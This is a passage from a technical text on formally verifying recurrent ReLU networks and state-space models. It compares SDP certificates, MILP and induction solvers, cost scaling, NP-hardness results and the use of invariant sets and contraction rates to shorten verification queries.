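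The same paper bounds the $\ell_2$ gain of a second network, with four states, two ReLU units, three inputs and three outputs. With constraints over one step, the bound is 34.4 for slope constraints and 7.56 for ReLU constraints. Over six steps the bounds fall to 4.26 and 3.13. The paper gives no lower bound, but it prints the network's matrices, and a constant input is enough to find one. (The paper lists no direct path from the inputs to the outputs or to the ReLU units, so the calculation takes those terms as zero.)

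Holding the three inputs at 1, −1.5 and −2 keeps one ReLU off and eventually switches the other on. The outputs settle at about −3.80, 6.21 and −3.43. The output vector then has length 8.05 and the input vector has length 2.69, so the ratio of output to input approaches 2.99 over a long run. The true gain therefore lies between 2.99 and the ReLU bound of 3.13, so the bound is at most 5% too high.

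The slope bound of 4.26 is at least 36% too high, and part of the excess comes from relying on slope constraints. The zero function, like a ReLU, has a slope between 0 and 1. Replacing both ReLUs with it makes the network linear, and the constant input −1, 1.2, 1 then gives a ratio of 3.40. No certificate based on slope constraints can therefore prove a bound below 3.40 for this network, however many steps it links. The gap between 3.40 and 4.26 may come from the form of the proof.

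This test generally takes little compute. An engineer replaces each activation with a fixed slope between 0 and 1, which turns the network into a linear system, and computes that system's gain. If the gain exceeds the requirement, slope constraints can't prove the requirement, and effort is better spent on ReLU-specific constraints.

**Fixing the form of $V$ can loosen the bound.** A quadratic $V$ treats the states $h$ and $-h$ alike, and network C shows how this loosens the bound when the network itself does not. A quadratic $V$ is enough for a linear system, because Revay and colleagues use the classical result that such a system is stable exactly when a suitable $P$ exists. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints*, by Vahedi Noori and colleagues, has an example with four ReLU units in which the ReLU feedback is multiplied by an adjustable factor. Setting the factor to 0 makes the system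 linear, and both of the paper's sets of constraints then give the exact gain of 39.8. Running a new implementation with the activations switched off is therefore a useful check, since any gap between the bound and the exact gain is then a programming error.

The proof usually also requires $P$ to be positive semidefinite, so that $V$ is never negative. According to *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, the original IQC theorem of Megretski and Rantzer does not need this condition. However, that theorem proves a property of inputs and outputs, while the newer proof uses the condition on $P$ to show that the internal state also returns to zero.

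A gain certificate can be exact over all inputs and still overstate the gain on the inputs that matter. If the inputs to network A always lie between −1 and 0, the output is always 0, yet the certified gain of 2 is correct for inputs in general. Searching only the allowed inputs would place the gain between 0 and 2 and suggest that the certificate is poor. A second search over all inputs reaches 1.98, so the certificate overstates the general gain by at most 0.02. The gap in the first search comes from restricting the inputs.

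Hashemi and colleagues measured this effect on a feed-forward ReLU classifier of handwritten digits with 200 hidden units. Their Lipschitz bound was 14.4 for all inputs and 6.75 for inputs within 0.059 per pixel of one image. Using the local bound, they could certify that changes of up to 0.059 per pixel leave the answer unchanged, compared with only 0.028 using the global bound. On random tanh networks, the local bound rose towards the global one as the region grew, so restricting the inputs helps little when the requirement covers a large region.

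### Where a solver method loses

A small variation on network A shows the typical losses of solver-based methods. It stores the same state twice:

$$a_t = b_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\,a_{t-1} - b_{t-1} + u_t), \qquad |u_t| \le 1, \qquad a_0 = b_0 = 0.$$

Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal, $1.5a - b$ is $0.5a$, and the network behaves exactly like network A. It meets the requirement that its output $a_t$ stay at or below 2.5.

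**Interval growth.** Interval propagation keeps separate ranges for $a$ and $b$, so it does not use their equality. The upper limit for the next $a$ combines the largest $a$ with the smallest $b$, which is 0, so each step multiplies the limit by 1.5 and adds 1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound on $a$ | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 13.2 | 113 |
| Largest value of $a$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 |

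The interval bounds prove the requirement for two steps. At step 10 they are about 57 times too high, and this factor keeps growing exponentially. Feeding the network ten ones shows the problem, because the lower end of the bracket stays near 2 while the upper end rises. When a bound grows exponentially with $T$ but the search result levels off, the method is usually losing a relation between the units. An exact MILP keeps this relation because it uses the same variables for $a$ and $b$ in every constraint.

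**The invariant template can be too simple.** A search limited to boxes of the form $0 \le a \le R$, $0 \le b \le R$ fails for every $R$, because the corner $a = R$, $b = 0$ can lead to $1.5R + 1$, which exceeds $R$. The straight lines in time that Jacoby and colleagues use also fail, because a line with slope $\alpha$ would need $\alpha t \ge 1.5\,\alpha(t-1) + 1$, which is impossible from step 3 on. If the condition $a = b$ is added to the template, the box with $R = 2$ passes.

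**The induction depth can be too small.** With $k = 1$, the solver may start the induction step from $a = 2.5$ and $b = 0$. The next output is then 4.75, so the proof fails. With $k = 2$ the proof succeeds, because $a$ and $b$ are equal after one step from any state. If $a \le 2.5$ at that point, the next output is at most $0.5 \times 2.5 + 1 = 2.25$.

When an attempt fails, we can compare the state the solver returns, such as $a = 2.5$, $b = 0$, with states from real runs. If it breaks a pattern that holds in all of those runs, that pattern is a good candidate for the missing condition.

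### What each negative answer means

"Infeasible" has opposite meanings in the two kinds of method. An SDP searches for a proof, so "infeasible" means it found none. An MILP built from the negated requirement searches for a violation, so "infeasible" means no violation exists and the requirement holds. SMT-based tools usually report the second result as "unsatisfiable".

| Answer | What happened | What follows for the requirement |
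|---|---|---|
| Infeasible, from an SDP | No certificate of the chosen form exists | Nothing, in general |
| Infeasible or unsatisfiable, from a solver searching for violations | No allowed input breaks the requirement at this length | It holds at this length |
| Unknown | An incomplete method finished, but its bounds did not settle the question | Nothing |
| Timeout | The search stopped early | Nothing yet, though the partial result may still narrow the bracket |
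| Counterexample that the real network reproduces | An allowed input breaks the requirement | It is false |
| Counterexample that the real network does not reproduce | The solver used a state or an output that the network cannot reach | Nothing |
| No bad input found by sampling or gradient ascent | The search failed | Nothing |

An infeasible stability test does not by itself prove that a recurrent network is unstable. In the example with four ReLU units, the complete set of constraints proved stability well past the point where the simpler set became infeasible. Even the 1.10 that the complete set reaches is only a lower limit on the true threshold, because Vahedi Noori and colleagues expect the system to become unstable eventually but show no run that diverges. For a linear system, an infeasible test does prove instability, because every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function.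 An SDP solver's failure near the boundary may also be due to rounding error, so the test should be rerun with a slightly weaker requirement.

A longer time limit can turn a timeout into an answer, but it won't change an "unknown", because the method had already finished. Resolving an "unknown" requires tighter bounds, a richer template or a greater depth.

A timeout can still be informative if the engineer asks the solver to maximize the output instead of asking whether it can exceed a limit. Branch-and-bound then tracks the largest output found so far and an upper bound over the remaining cases throughout the search. In the three-step query on network B, the upper bound after the first split was 5, and the inputs −3, 0, 3 already give an output of 3. Stopping there would show that the maximum is between 3 and 5, which proves a limit of 5.5 and refutes a limit of 2.

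A counterexample's inputs need replaying on the real network, because relaxed activations, unreachable starting states in an induction step and solver rounding all produced false counterexamples in earlier examples. If the output exceeds the limit by only a tiny amount, the inputs should be replayed both in exact or higher-precision arithmetic and in the deployed network's arithmetic, because the output may exceed the limit in one but not the other.

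### Published comparisons

Few papers on recurrent networks report both a certified upper bound and a lower bound. For two of the examples above, the papers give the upper bound, and a short calculation gives the lower bound.

| Network | Quantity | Certified bound | Lower bound | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ReLUs and four linear modes (Vahedi Noori and colleagues, 2026) | gain | 1.136 | 1, from a single pulse | at most 14% |
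| Two ReLUs and four states (Vahedi Noori and colleagues, 2024) | gain | 3.13 | 2.99, from a constant input | at most 5% |
| ReLU networks with ten states, trained with a guarantee (Revay and colleagues) | incremental gain | fixed before training, for example 3 | from gradient ascent | shown only in a plot |

The first two networks are too small to show how loose the bounds become with hundreds of units.

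The third comparison is the most realistic, because the networks were trained to predict something: the position of the last of four connected masses, given the force on the first. Revay and colleagues describe their guaranteed bounds as "quite tight" to the sensitivities that gradient ascent found, especially for the networks with a gain limit of 3. Training may partly explain this. If a higher gain would fit the data better, training pushes the network's true gain up towards the limit. An unconstrained network has no limit for its gain to approach, so a certificate computed after training may be much looser.

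The same plot includes an LSTM that predicted about as well as a network with guaranteed finite gain but was far more sensitive to changes in its input. The plot shows only a lower bound on the LSTM's sensitivity, so the true value could be higher.

None of these recurrent comparisons includes both a control certificate and a complete solver's answer. The closest comparison uses a feed-forward network. Hashemi and colleagues took a random ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, and plotted their SDP bound on its local Lipschitz constant alongside the exact value from a mixed-integer program and sampled values. Their bound was tighter than those of two faster methods. They kept the network small because the exact method does not scale.

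One obstacle to such a test on a recurrent network is that most certificates bound energy, which a solver for linear constraints cannot handle. Bounding the output instead avoids this problem, because the matrix $P$ gives an invariant ellipsoid that limits the output, and a solver can compute the largest output over $T$ steps. On network A, the ellipsoid limits the output to 2 for sequences of any length. A complete solver finds a maximum of $2(1 - 2^{-T})$, which is 1.5 after two steps and 1.998 after ten. The certificate overstates the two-step maximum by a third and the ten-step maximum by 0.1%, so a comparison should use sequences long enough for the state to build up.

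## How cost grows with hidden dimension and sequence length

Network A has one hidden unit, so every method finishes almost immediately. On larger networks, running time depends mainly on the hidden dimension $n$ and the sequence length $T$.

| Method | What the program searches over | Effect of a longer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| SDP certificate for every length | $n(n+1)/2$ entries of $P$, plus the multipliers | none |
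| Unrolled MILP | up to $nT$ binary variables | more binary variables at every step |
| Induction step | up to $n$ binary variables | none, but someone has to supply an invariant |

The matrix $P$ has 5,050 unknowns for $n = 100$ and 500,500 for $n = 1{,}000$. An MILP with $n = 64$ and $T = 10$ has up to 640 binary variables. These counts are not comparable, because an SDP solver's time grows polynomially with the number of unknowns, while an MILP solver's time can double with each binary variable.

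### One iteration of an SDP solver

Most SDP solvers use an interior-point method. Write the LMI as $F(z) = F_0 + \sum_i z_i F_i \succ 0$, where $z$ lists the $K$ unknowns and $F$ has $s$ rows. The solver minimizes $\gamma^2 - \mu \log\det F(z)$, whose second term is a logarithmic barrier, and it lowers $\mu$ step by step. Each iteration is a Newton step, which solves

$$H\,\Delta z = -g, \qquad H_{ij} = \mu\,\mathrm{tr}\big(F^{-1}F_i F^{-1}F_j\big),$$

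where $g$ is the gradient. Inverting $F$ takes about $s^3$ operations. Filling $H$ is cheap for a simple recurrent network, since each entry of $P$ appears in at most four places in the LMI. Solving for $\Delta z$ takes about $K^3/3$ operations, and with $K \approx n^2/2$ this step dominates:

$$\frac{K^3}{3} \approx \frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac{n^2}{2}\Big)^3 = \frac{n^6}{24}.$$

Doubling $n$ therefore multiplies the time by 64. The matrix $H$ takes about $2n^4$ bytes, so memory use grows 16-fold. The next table assumes one multiplier per unit, a computer that does $10^{11}$ operations per second, and 30 iterations per solve.

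| $n$ | Unknowns | Memory for $H$ | One iteration | 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,151 | 0.2 GB | 0.5 s | 14 s |
| 200 | 20,301 | 3.3 GB | 28 s | 14 min |
| 500 | 125,751 | 127 GB | 1.8 hours | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 2 TB | 4.9 days | 146 days |

By this arithmetic, an ordinary workstation can handle a full $P$ for a few hundred units. Beyond that it runs out of memory.

### Measured times

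*Linear Program-Based Stability Conditions for Nonlinear Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that SDP stability tests on general nonlinear systems used 150 to 250 MB of memory up to dimension 10, 0.8 to 1.5 GB between 50 and 100, and 2.5 to 5 GB from 200 upwards. The 3.3 GB calculated for $n = 200$ lies in the last range. In smaller dimensions the tests used more memory than $H$ alone would need, presumably because the software itself takes up memory. The paper describes the growth in running time as almost exponential, and a sixth power can look almost exponential over a short range of $n$.

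Vahedi Noori and colleagues timed the gain calculation on their recurrent network with four states and two ReLU units. With horizons of one to six steps, it took 0.28 to 0.61 seconds with slope constraints and 0.44 to 1.25 seconds with ReLU constraints. The largest of these programs has 311 unknowns, so by the formula one Newton step takes about a tenth of a millisecond. Nearly all of the measured time must therefore go into preparing the problem, so we can infer little from it about larger networks.

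Their stability benchmark is also misleading because its total times understate how much the time per SDP grows with sequence length. The time per SDP rose from about 0.28 seconds over one step to 0.48 over twelve, but the time for the whole search for the largest stable $\alpha$ rose only from 4.73 to 5.32 seconds. The search stops at a relative tolerance, so it needed about 17 SDPs to locate 0.65 over one step and only 11 to locate 181.5 over twelve.

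The largest recurrent networks in the gain examples above, those of Revay and colleagues, have ten states, far below the calculated limit. Vahedi Noori and colleagues leave larger networks for future work, so feasibility for $n$ between ten and a few hundred is based only on the calculation.

### Fewer unknowns in the certificate

The table assumes one multiplier per unit. The full set of products of nonnegative quantities needs $2n^2 + n$ multipliers for one step, or 20,100 for $n = 100$, which makes each iteration more than 100 times as long. Lifting three steps together raises the number of multipliers to 180,300 and the calculated time to about six hours per iteration.

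The complete set of ReLU constraints requires far more computation. In the SDP that Vahedi Noori and colleagues solve, each of the $2^n$ on/off patterns adds its own symmetric matrix of unknowns. Ten units need 56,320 of these unknowns, about as many as $P$ has for 335 units, and 20 units need 220 million. These counts are for relaxed copositivity conditions; testing copositivity exactly is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Vahedi Noori and colleagues recommend using a subset of the constraints for networks with more than a few units.

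Diagonal multipliers lose more precision on some networks than on others. For the three-unit feed-forward example, they gave a Lipschitz bound 6% higher than the complete set of multipliers did. They prove nothing about the network with feedback $-2h_{t-1}$, because the proof needs a product of terms from two time steps.

A diagonal $P$ saves more. It leaves $2n+1$ unknowns, or 2,001 for $n = 1{,}000$, and by the same count an iteration takes less than a second. The loss is easy to see on a linear system $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$ with

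$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1 \\ -1 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues of magnitude 0.53, so the system is stable and a full $P$ exists that proves it. With a diagonal $P$ whose entries are 1 and $q > 0$, the state $(1,0)$ has $V = 1$ and the next state, $(1.2,-1)$, has $V = 1.44 + q$. Since $V$ increases for every such $q$, no diagonal $P$ can prove stability.

One can also replace the semidefinite condition with linear inequalities and solve a linear program. In the 2025 memory comparison, linear programs used 300 to 600 MB from dimension 200 upwards, about a tenth of what the SDPs used. A simple way to get such a program is to require each diagonal entry to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For the gain of network A, the first row then requires $P \ge \lambda/2$ and the second requires $\lambda/2 \ge P + 1$, so the program finds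 no certificate for any $\gamma$. If one first measures the input in units of one half, the same program returns the exact gain of 2. But the right units depend on the certificate, which is not yet known.

### Unrolled programs and layer-by-layer bounds

An SDP for a fixed sequence length needs no $P$. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* uses one multiplier per hidden unit and time step. With $m$ inputs per step, the SDP's matrix has $mT + n(T+1)$ rows. For $n = 1{,}000$, $T = 10$ and $m = 10$, that is 11,100 rows and 10,001 unknowns, and an iteration takes an estimated 20 seconds, compared with 4.9 days for an SDP with a full $P$. The fixed-length SDP needs fewer operations than the one with a full $P$ as long as $T$ is below roughly a third of $n$.

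The bound gets looser as the sequence grows. On average over 100 trained networks, it was less than 1% above the largest ratio that gradient ascent found at length 1, and about 30% above it at long lengths (tests went up to 100 steps). Both the bound and the ratio levelled off by about step 10, which suggests that a short horizon captures most of the sensitivity but doesn't prove anything about longer sequences.

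In an unrolled network, only neighbouring steps share nonzero blocks in the matrix of the semidefinite condition. Chordal decomposition uses this sparsity to replace the large condition with many small ones. It keeps the full structure of the network, but the number of small conditions grows with depth.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) compares faster methods for deep feed-forward networks. ECLipsE solves one small SDP per layer and passes a single matrix to the next, so its running time grows linearly with depth and its memory use does not grow. Its bounds are nearly as tight as those of the full SDP. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small SDP with a formula that gives every unit in a layer the same multiplier. This is even faster, but the bounds are looser.

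The two-unit network with entries 0.8, 1, 0 and 0.8 illustrates the size of the loss. We run it for two steps without input and calculate how far a change in the starting state can move $h_2$.

| Method | Bound | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of $W$, squared | 2.08 | 14% |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.95 | 7% |
| Exact | 1.82 | none |

First-order solvers use only gradients, so they avoid storing $H$. EP-LipSDP rewrites the full Lipschitz problem as an eigenvalue problem for such solvers without changing the optimal bound. First-order methods usually converge slowly, so in practice one stops early and accepts a slightly worse bound. Low-rank solvers store the matrix variable of the dual problem as a product $RR^\top$ with few columns. Their result approaches the SDP bound from below, so one must recover the multipliers and check the LMI to obtain a certificate.

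Wang and colleagues also treat a feed-forward network in a feedback loop with a linear system. For a network with 20 input signals and ten layers of 100 units each, the full condition has 1,020 rows, and this number grows with depth. Their reduced condition has 220 rows at any depth, because it keeps only the last two layers and summarizes the rest through a Lipschitz calculation. But it adds coupling matrices with 7,050 unknowns, while the full condition has about 1,200 unknowns in total. By a rough count, the reduced condition is faster only for networks of around 50 layers or more.

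The alternative that needs the least computation is a small-gain test with 120 rows, which replaces the network with one Lipschitz constant. This test fails on the two-unit network above, whose one-step Lipschitz constant is 1.44, although using the weights 1 and 10 proves that network stable.

Certification by construction moves the computation into training, so there is no SDP to solve afterwards, but it restricts what the network can learn. *R2DN* measured how long such networks take to run and train on sequences of 128 steps. The time rose steeply with expressive power for recurrent equilibrium networks, but very little for the paper's newer design.

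### Binary variables

An MILP with 640 binary variables has about $10^{193}$ on/off patterns, but solvers check very few of them. The ten-step query on the 64-unit Lunar Lander policy took 553 seconds.

The growth rate is more useful for planning than the worst case. In that experiment the time rose 11-fold between steps 5 and 10, or about 1.6-fold per step. At the same rate, 20 steps would take 19 hours and 30 steps about three months. An engineer can estimate the growth rate for another network by timing the query at two or three short sequence lengths, though the times of single runs vary a lot.

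An induction step has at most $n$ binary variables, or $kn$ for $k$-induction, and often far fewer. A condition on the next state involves only the units that appear in it, so if each face of the invariant involves two units, each query has at most two binary variables. An invariant that bounds each unit separately needs none. For a ReLU network with states $0 \le h_i \le R_i$, it is enough to solve

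$$R = W^+R + r,$$

where $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $r_i \ge 0$ is the most that the input and bias can add to unit $i$. A solution with no negative entries is an invariant box for every sequence length. For the two-unit network it gives 30 and 5, exactly the values that the states approach. With 1,000 units, solving the equations takes a fraction of a second.

These boxes become rare as $n$ grows, because the equation ignores negative weights, which in a typical network cancel much of the effect of the positive ones. In a random $W$ at the edge of stability, entries are typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and the positive entries in a row add up to about $0.4\sqrt n$, which is 4 for 100 units and 13 for 1,000. A box requires repeated multiplication by $W^+$ to shrink every vector, but row sums this large make some vectors grow. Trained weights are not random, but a dense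 network of this size is unlikely to have a box invariant unless training encouraged one.

### Why one step can already be hard

Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a requirement is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. That proof is the on/off pattern of the units, since a linear program can then find a violating input. The problem is complete because a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

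The proof of hardness translates logic puzzles into networks. Take a formula such as "($x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$) and …", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies it. This is the standard NP-complete problem. Let each $x_i$ be an input between 0 and 1. Two units per input compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.25 - x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.75),$$

which equals 0.25 at 0 and 1 and is smaller everywhere in between. Requiring at least 0.25 therefore forces each input to be 0 or 1. One more unit per clause computes, for the clause above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$. It is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the query requires it to be at most 0. The query has a solution exactly when the formula does.

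All these units lie in a single layer, so even one step of a recurrent network is hard to check as $n$ grows. Induction removes $T$ from the problem but not this difficulty. A violation always has a short proof, but no known kind of short proof covers every safe network. Trained networks are usually much easier to check than networks built from puzzles, so NP-completeness does not predict how long a particular query will take.

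### State-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks used for language and other long sequences. Each layer updates its state by $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$, with no activation function in the loop, and a ReLU network then processes the result. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study how hard it is to decide whether some input sequence makes such a model accept, which is the same kind of question a solver answers when it searches for a violation. They distinguish models with one fixed matrix $A$ from models with a diagonal $A_t$ that depends on the current input.

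| Setting | Fixed matrix | Diagonal matrix that depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers, any length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Length at most $T$, with $T$ written as $T$ marks | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length at most $T$, with $T$ written in binary digits | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Fixed number of bits per value, any length | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from six bits |

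PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, possibly in exponential time. How $T$ is written matters because these classes measure difficulty relative to that length. A limit of one million takes 20 binary digits to write but allows runs of a million steps.

In the undecidability proof, the model checks the run of a simple machine with two counters. A linear layer can track the counters exactly by adding or subtracting 1 at each step. A second layer computes $h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t$, which stores past inputs in the digits of one number. The ReLU network can then read the previous state from that number and compare it with the current one. The linear recurrence therefore does not make unlimited-length verification easier in general.

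Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable. A model with $L$ layers, each storing $d$ numbers of $b$ bits, has finitely many states, so a long enough run must repeat one. Cutting out the steps between the two visits gives a shorter run that ends in the same state. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if the model accepts any sequence, it accepts one of length at most $2^{2Ldb}$. A program can search these sequences one symbol at a time, storing only the current state and a counter.

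The same argument applies to an ordinary recurrent network in fixed-width arithmetic, whose state has $nb$ bits for $n$ units and $b$-bit numbers. Network D has two units, so with 8-bit numbers it has 65,536 states. With 256 possible inputs, it has about 17 million transitions. A program can check them all in seconds and decide whether the output stays within a given limit at every sequence length. The result applies to the rounded network, which is the one that runs. With 64 units there are $2^{512}$ states, too many to check this way.

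### Practical methods by size and length

"Small" means up to about 100 units and "large" about 1,000. "Calculated" entries come from the cost model.

| $n$ | $T$ | Practical method | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 10 | exact MILP | 553 s for 64 units | measured |
| Small | hundreds | linear-in-time invariant of Jacoby and colleagues, checked by a solver | 2.5 s for 180 steps on a small network | measured |
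| Small | hundreds or unlimited | SDP with a full $P$ | about 1 s for 4 states | measured |
| | | | 14 s for 100 units | calculated |
| Small | unlimited | invariant search with MILP | 5 to 12 s for 32 units (Cart Pole) | measured |
| Large | about 10 | SDP with one multiplier per unit and step | about 10 minutes | calculated |
| Large | hundreds or unlimited | SDP with a diagonal $P$, or a box invariant, where one exists | under a minute | calculated |
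| Large | hundreds or unlimited | gain or contraction built in during training | no SDP after training | measured at 128 steps, by expressive power instead of $n$ |
| Large | hundreds or unlimited | SDP with a full $P$ | 146 days and 2 TB, so not practical | calculated |

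## Giving a solver the invariant set or contraction rate from a control certificate

Every extra step makes an unrolled query slower. An SDP certificate covers every sequence length but can express only a few kinds of requirement. Parts of the certificate can still shorten a solver's query. An invariant set limits the states the query has to start from, and a contraction rate limits how many past inputs it has to include. With either one, a query of a few steps can prove a requirement for every sequence length.

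### Starting a short query from an invariant set

Suppose that five zero inputs in a row must always bring the output of network A to 0.1 or less. The zeros can follow any number of other inputs, so unrolling from $h_0 = 0$ would take a separate query for every time at which they might begin. But the state $s_0$ just before the first zero always lies in the invariant interval $[0,2]$, so one query covers all of these times:

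$$0 \le s_0 \le 2, \qquad s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,5, \qquad s_5 > 0.1.$$

Five halvings leave at most $2/32 = 0.0625$. The query has no solution, and the requirement holds at every time.

Without the interval, the solver may start from any state and can return $s_0 = 4$, which leads to $4/32 = 0.125$. This is a false alarm, because inputs between −1 and 1 never bring network A's state to 4.

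A proof that starts from an invariant set is sound because the set contains every state the network can reach. The set may also contain states the network never reaches, so a counterexample is conclusive only if some inputs lead from $h_0$ to the state where the counterexample starts.

A loose set often adds only a few steps to the proof. In the two-unit network with entries 0.8, 1, 0 and 0.8, suppose a run of zero inputs must bring $h_1$ down to 1. The table shows how many zeros the proof needs from each of three starting sets, two of which are boxes around the ellipsoids computed earlier.

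| Starting set | Limit on $h_1$ | Limit on $h_2$ | Zero inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest values the network approaches | 30 | 5 | 24 |
| Box around the ellipsoid with weights 1, 25 | 54.4 | 10.9 | 28 |
| Box around the ellipsoid with weights 1, 10 | 126 | 40 | 34 |

The worst box has a bound on $h_2$ that is eight times too large, and it adds ten steps. However, if the required deadline is 24 steps, both boxes produce false alarms.

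### Replacing old inputs with a margin

Contraction allows the query to start from a single state. Any long run of network A can be compared with a second run that starts at 0 eight steps before the end and receives the same last eight inputs. The first run's state at that point lies in $[0,2]$, so the two runs are at most 2 apart. The gap at least halves at each step, so after eight steps it is at most $2/256 \approx 0.008$. Inputs older than eight steps can therefore change the output by at most 0.008.

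If a solver proves that every eight-step run from 0 ends at or below $c - 0.008$, then every longer run ends at or below $c$. The solver doesn't have to check shorter runs separately, because network A stays at 0 while its inputs are 0. Any shorter run can therefore be reproduced by an eight-step run whose first inputs are 0. In a network with a bias, the solver also has to check the outputs at steps 1 to 7.

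For example, suppose the output must be at most 0.21 whenever the last eight inputs were at most 0.1. Starting from state 0, such inputs produce an output of at most 0.1993, which is below $0.21 - 0.008 = 0.202$. The requirement therefore holds after a run of any length.

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, prove the general version. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $\lambda < 1$, changing an input by $\delta$ moves the next state by at most $L_x\delta$, and the output moves at most $L_f$ times as far as the state. If the inputs have size at most $B$, then dropping all but the last $k$ inputs changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$ when

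$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\log\!\big(L_f L_x B \,/\, ((1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon)\big)}{\log(1/\lambda)}.$$

For network A, $L_f = L_x = B = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so $\varepsilon = 2/256$ gives $k = 8$. If the network rests at 0 without input, $L_xB/(1-\lambda)$ bounds the state's distance from 0. Otherwise, an invariant set can provide the bound. Miller and Hardt use the result to explain why feed-forward networks can often replace recurrent ones. Its use for shortening a verification query is derived from their lemma, and they do not test it.

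Let $v$ be the largest output that the solver finds over $k$ steps from the real starting state. If $v > c$, the run that produced it violates the limit $c$. If $v \le c - \varepsilon$, the limit holds for runs of every length. If $c - \varepsilon < v \le c$, the solver has to try a larger $k$, which makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. Given enough time, this settles every output limit except possibly one exactly equal to the smallest limit that holds. This does not contradict the undecidability theorems, which cover networks that do not contract.

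The margin is even smaller for local robustness. Suppose each input in a recording of 2,000 can change by up to 0.1. Eight steps before the end, the state of network A under the changed inputs is at most 0.2 from the recorded state, so the query can start from the recorded state at that step. By the end, the earlier changes contribute at most $0.2/256 \approx 0.0008$, and the solver only has to handle the last eight of the 2,000 steps.

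### When the network forgets slowly

The horizon $k$ grows quickly as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The next table keeps the other constants at 1 and the margin at $2/256$.

| Rate $\lambda$ | Largest distance from 0 | Steps $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 941 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,754 |

The longest exact query on the 64-unit Lunar Lander policy covered ten steps. A horizon that short would require a contraction rate of about 0.56, and a 941-step query is infeasible for an exact solver on a network of that size.

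The rate must come from a certificate that compares two runs, because a plain gain certificate doesn't bound the distance between them. Revay and colleagues show that their matrix inequality implies $V_{t+1} \le \alpha V_t$ for some $\alpha < 1$ when two runs receive the same inputs. $V$ is a squared length, so the rate in the formula above is $\sqrt\alpha$. For example, a certificate with $\alpha = 0.98$ gives a rate of about 0.99.

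The certificate also measures distance with the weights in $P$, which can give a horizon where ordinary distance gives none. One step of the two-unit network can stretch ordinary length by a factor of 1.44, so Miller and Hardt's condition fails. With weights 1 and 25, the rate is 0.906 and the state stays within 54.4 of 0, so 64 steps are enough to reduce the effect of old inputs on $h_1$ to 0.1. An exact calculation from the largest states, 30 and 5, gives 36 steps, so the certificate makes the query nearly twice as long as necessary.

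Training can make a network contract, but the effect on performance depends on the architecture. Miller and Hardt kept the norm of $W$ below 1 during training, and their simple recurrent network predicted words slightly better than the unconstrained one, with a perplexity of 143.5 against 146.7 (lower is better). Their conditions for LSTMs are much stricter, and imposing them raised perplexity from 95.7 to 113.2. Both constraints ensure only that the contraction rate is below 1, so a network that satisfies them may still need a horizon of thousands of steps. A short horizon also means a short memory, so no network with an eight-step horizon and a small margin can solve a task that depends on an input from 500 steps ago.

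### Tighter constants for the ReLU constraints

The big-M encoding needs a lower limit $-L$ and an upper limit $M$ on each ReLU's input. Limits computed step by step often grow with $T$, while an invariant set gives limits that hold at every step. In network A, this input is $0.5h_{t-1} + u_t$ with $h_{t-1}$ between 0 and 2, so $L = 1$ and $M = 2$ for any sequence length.

The saving is larger in the variant that stores the same state twice, $a_t = b_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\,a_{t-1} - b_{t-1} + u_t)$. By step 10, interval propagation gives $M \approx 113$ and $L \approx 76$. The quadratic function $V = (1.5a - b)^2$ proves $L = M = 2$ at every step. If $V \le 1$, the value entering the ReLUs lies between −2 and 2, so both states become the same number between 0 and 2. Then $1.5a - b = 0.5a \le 1$, so $V \le 1$ again. At step 10, the area of the triangle that relaxes the ReLU shrinks from about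 4,300 to 2.

State limits can also show whether a ReLU unit is on or off before branching starts. Suppose network A has an alarm unit $r_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_t - 2.5)$. This unit is always off within the invariant interval, so it needs no binary variable at any step. If a query allowed starting states up to 10, the unit would need a binary variable at each of the first three steps, because the state could still be as high as 6, 4 and 3 at those steps.

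Zhang and Xu need limits of this kind for their hybrid zonotopes. Computing the tightest limits would require two MILPs per unit, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, so they use linear bound propagation instead. Their sets stay exact with looser limits but need more binary coefficients. An invariant set could replace the propagated limits wherever it gives tighter ones. Zhang and Xu do not try this, and they describe matrix inequalities for recurrent networks in control loops as a separate line of work on stability.

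### Fitting an ellipsoid into linear constraints

An SDP certificate usually gives an ellipsoid, the set of states with $h^\top P h \le c$. MILP solvers take linear constraints and many other verifiers take boxes, so the ellipsoid has to be enclosed in something with flat faces. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest value of any linear expression $a^\top h$ on the ellipsoid:

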